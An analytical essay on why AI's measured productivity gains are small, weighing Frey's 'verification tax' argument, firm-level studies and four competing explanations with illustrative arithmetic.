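Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, expects disappointing growth even after firms have had time to adjust. Computers made it faster to calculate and to find, store and send information. A source found online was the same as the library's copy, and a spreadsheet used the same arithmetic people did by hand. AI, however, produces the writing, code or analysis itself, and can make errors that look correct.

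Someone accountable for the result therefore has to check it, which requires the expertise that AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls this a "verification tax", and the net gain is the time AI saves on a draft minus the time people spend checking it.

Frey illustrates the argument with two studies. Customer-support staff, whose answers are fairly easy to evaluate, became about 14 percent more productive with an AI assistant. Experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects became about 19 percent slower with AI tools, because they spent so much time prompting, waiting and correcting. Better audit trails, professional standards and insurance would help, but Frey thinks these change much more slowly than AI models.

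Checking AI's output takes a lot of time now, but the argument doesn't establish that it always will. The programmers used tools from early 2025, and newer agents make fewer mistakes. Automated tests and sampling can also reduce the time spent checking. Unlike a tax, checking is avoidable, because a firm can do without AI on tasks where checking would cost more than AI saves. As long as firms can tell which tasks those are, checking limits how much they gain from AI but doesn't make them worse off.

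Frey also cites productivity growth of just 0.2 percent in the San Francisco Fed's adjusted figures for late 2025. By the same test, computers would have seemed to have little economic effect at first, because firms invested heavily in information technology from the 1970s to the 1990s before productivity took off. ChatGPT is only four years old. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* compares the present with the 1990s, when it was also hard to recognise a boom at its start.

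The Substack essay *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* argues that an AI productivity boom has already begun, and discusses a bet between economists on future productivity growth. Fast growth in output per hour would not prove the essay right, because data-centre construction also raises output per hour.

Between 1996 and 2004, TFP grew 1.5 points a year faster than it did afterwards, which adds up to about 14 percent over nine years. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work makes up a third of the economy's costs. If so, AI would have to make all of that work roughly 40 percent cheaper to match that gain, after including the cost of checking AI's output. The gains in customer support are well short of that. Frey could easily be right about the next few years, but a 40 percent saving would be realistic for much office work if agents needed little checking.

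### Four explanations for the small effect

Bottleneck tasks, slow adoption, unmeasured benefits and small true gains all predict weak national figures. They differ in what should be happening inside firms.

| Explanation | What we should see | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck tasks | Some tasks get much faster, but finished output barely rises even at heavy users | Time per step and finished output at the same firm |
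| Slow adoption | Finished output rises a lot at heavy users, but few firms are heavy users | Finished output at firms that use AI more and less |
| Unmeasured benefits | Better products, more free time or new know-how, with little change in sales | Time-use surveys, quality ratings and records of staff time |
| Small true gains | Tasks take about as long as before once people have checked the result | Randomised trials that time the whole job |

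Slow adoption is part of the answer. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Economists at a conference in November 2026 described its use as "wide but shallow" and said that firms, rather than technology, set the pace of adoption (Central Banking, *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh*, 2026). Some firms tried AI and gave it up, according to a February speech from the Federal Reserve (2026).

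But adoption does not seem to be the only problem, because firms that have adopted AI are not doing much better. At the software firms that Chen and Stratton studied, agents increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished work. We would expect this if **bottleneck tasks** limit output, though software is only one industry.

The explanation that AI's true gains are small is hard to reconcile with the better experiments, in which people finished real tasks faster or did them better. It is more plausible for work that is difficult to check. Companies are more confident about AI than the national data justify. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, though they have an incentive to appear modern.

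**Unmeasured benefits** exist but may be small. GDP leaves out the value people get from a free chatbot and from the dog walks that some employees take in the time AI saves them. If 150 million Americans each got $20 a month of free value, the total would be $36 billion a year, or about 0.1 percent of GDP. At $100 a month, it would be about 0.6 percent. Even the larger amount would be a one-time addition, not extra growth every year.

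The four explanations can also work together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose AI could halve the cost of tasks that make up a fifth of all costs, a potential gain of about 10 percent. If only firms that produce a third of the economy's output use it seriously, the gain falls to 3.3 percent. If 40 percent of that passes through to finished output, the gain falls to 1.3 percent. If a fifth of what remains takes a form that statistics don't capture, the measured gain is 1.1 percent, or less than 0.4 points a year over three years.

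An effect that small is hard to detect in national data. If annual TFP growth normally varies by about one point around its average, economists would need about eleven years of data to distinguish Aghion and Bunel's median estimate of 0.68 points from Acemoglu's 0.07. They could learn much sooner from firms' records which estimate is closer. If the firms that use AI most finish individual tasks faster but deliver no more to customers, wider adoption will mostly increase the work waiting at bottlenecks. If those firms deliver much more, the national gain should grow as other firms catch up.
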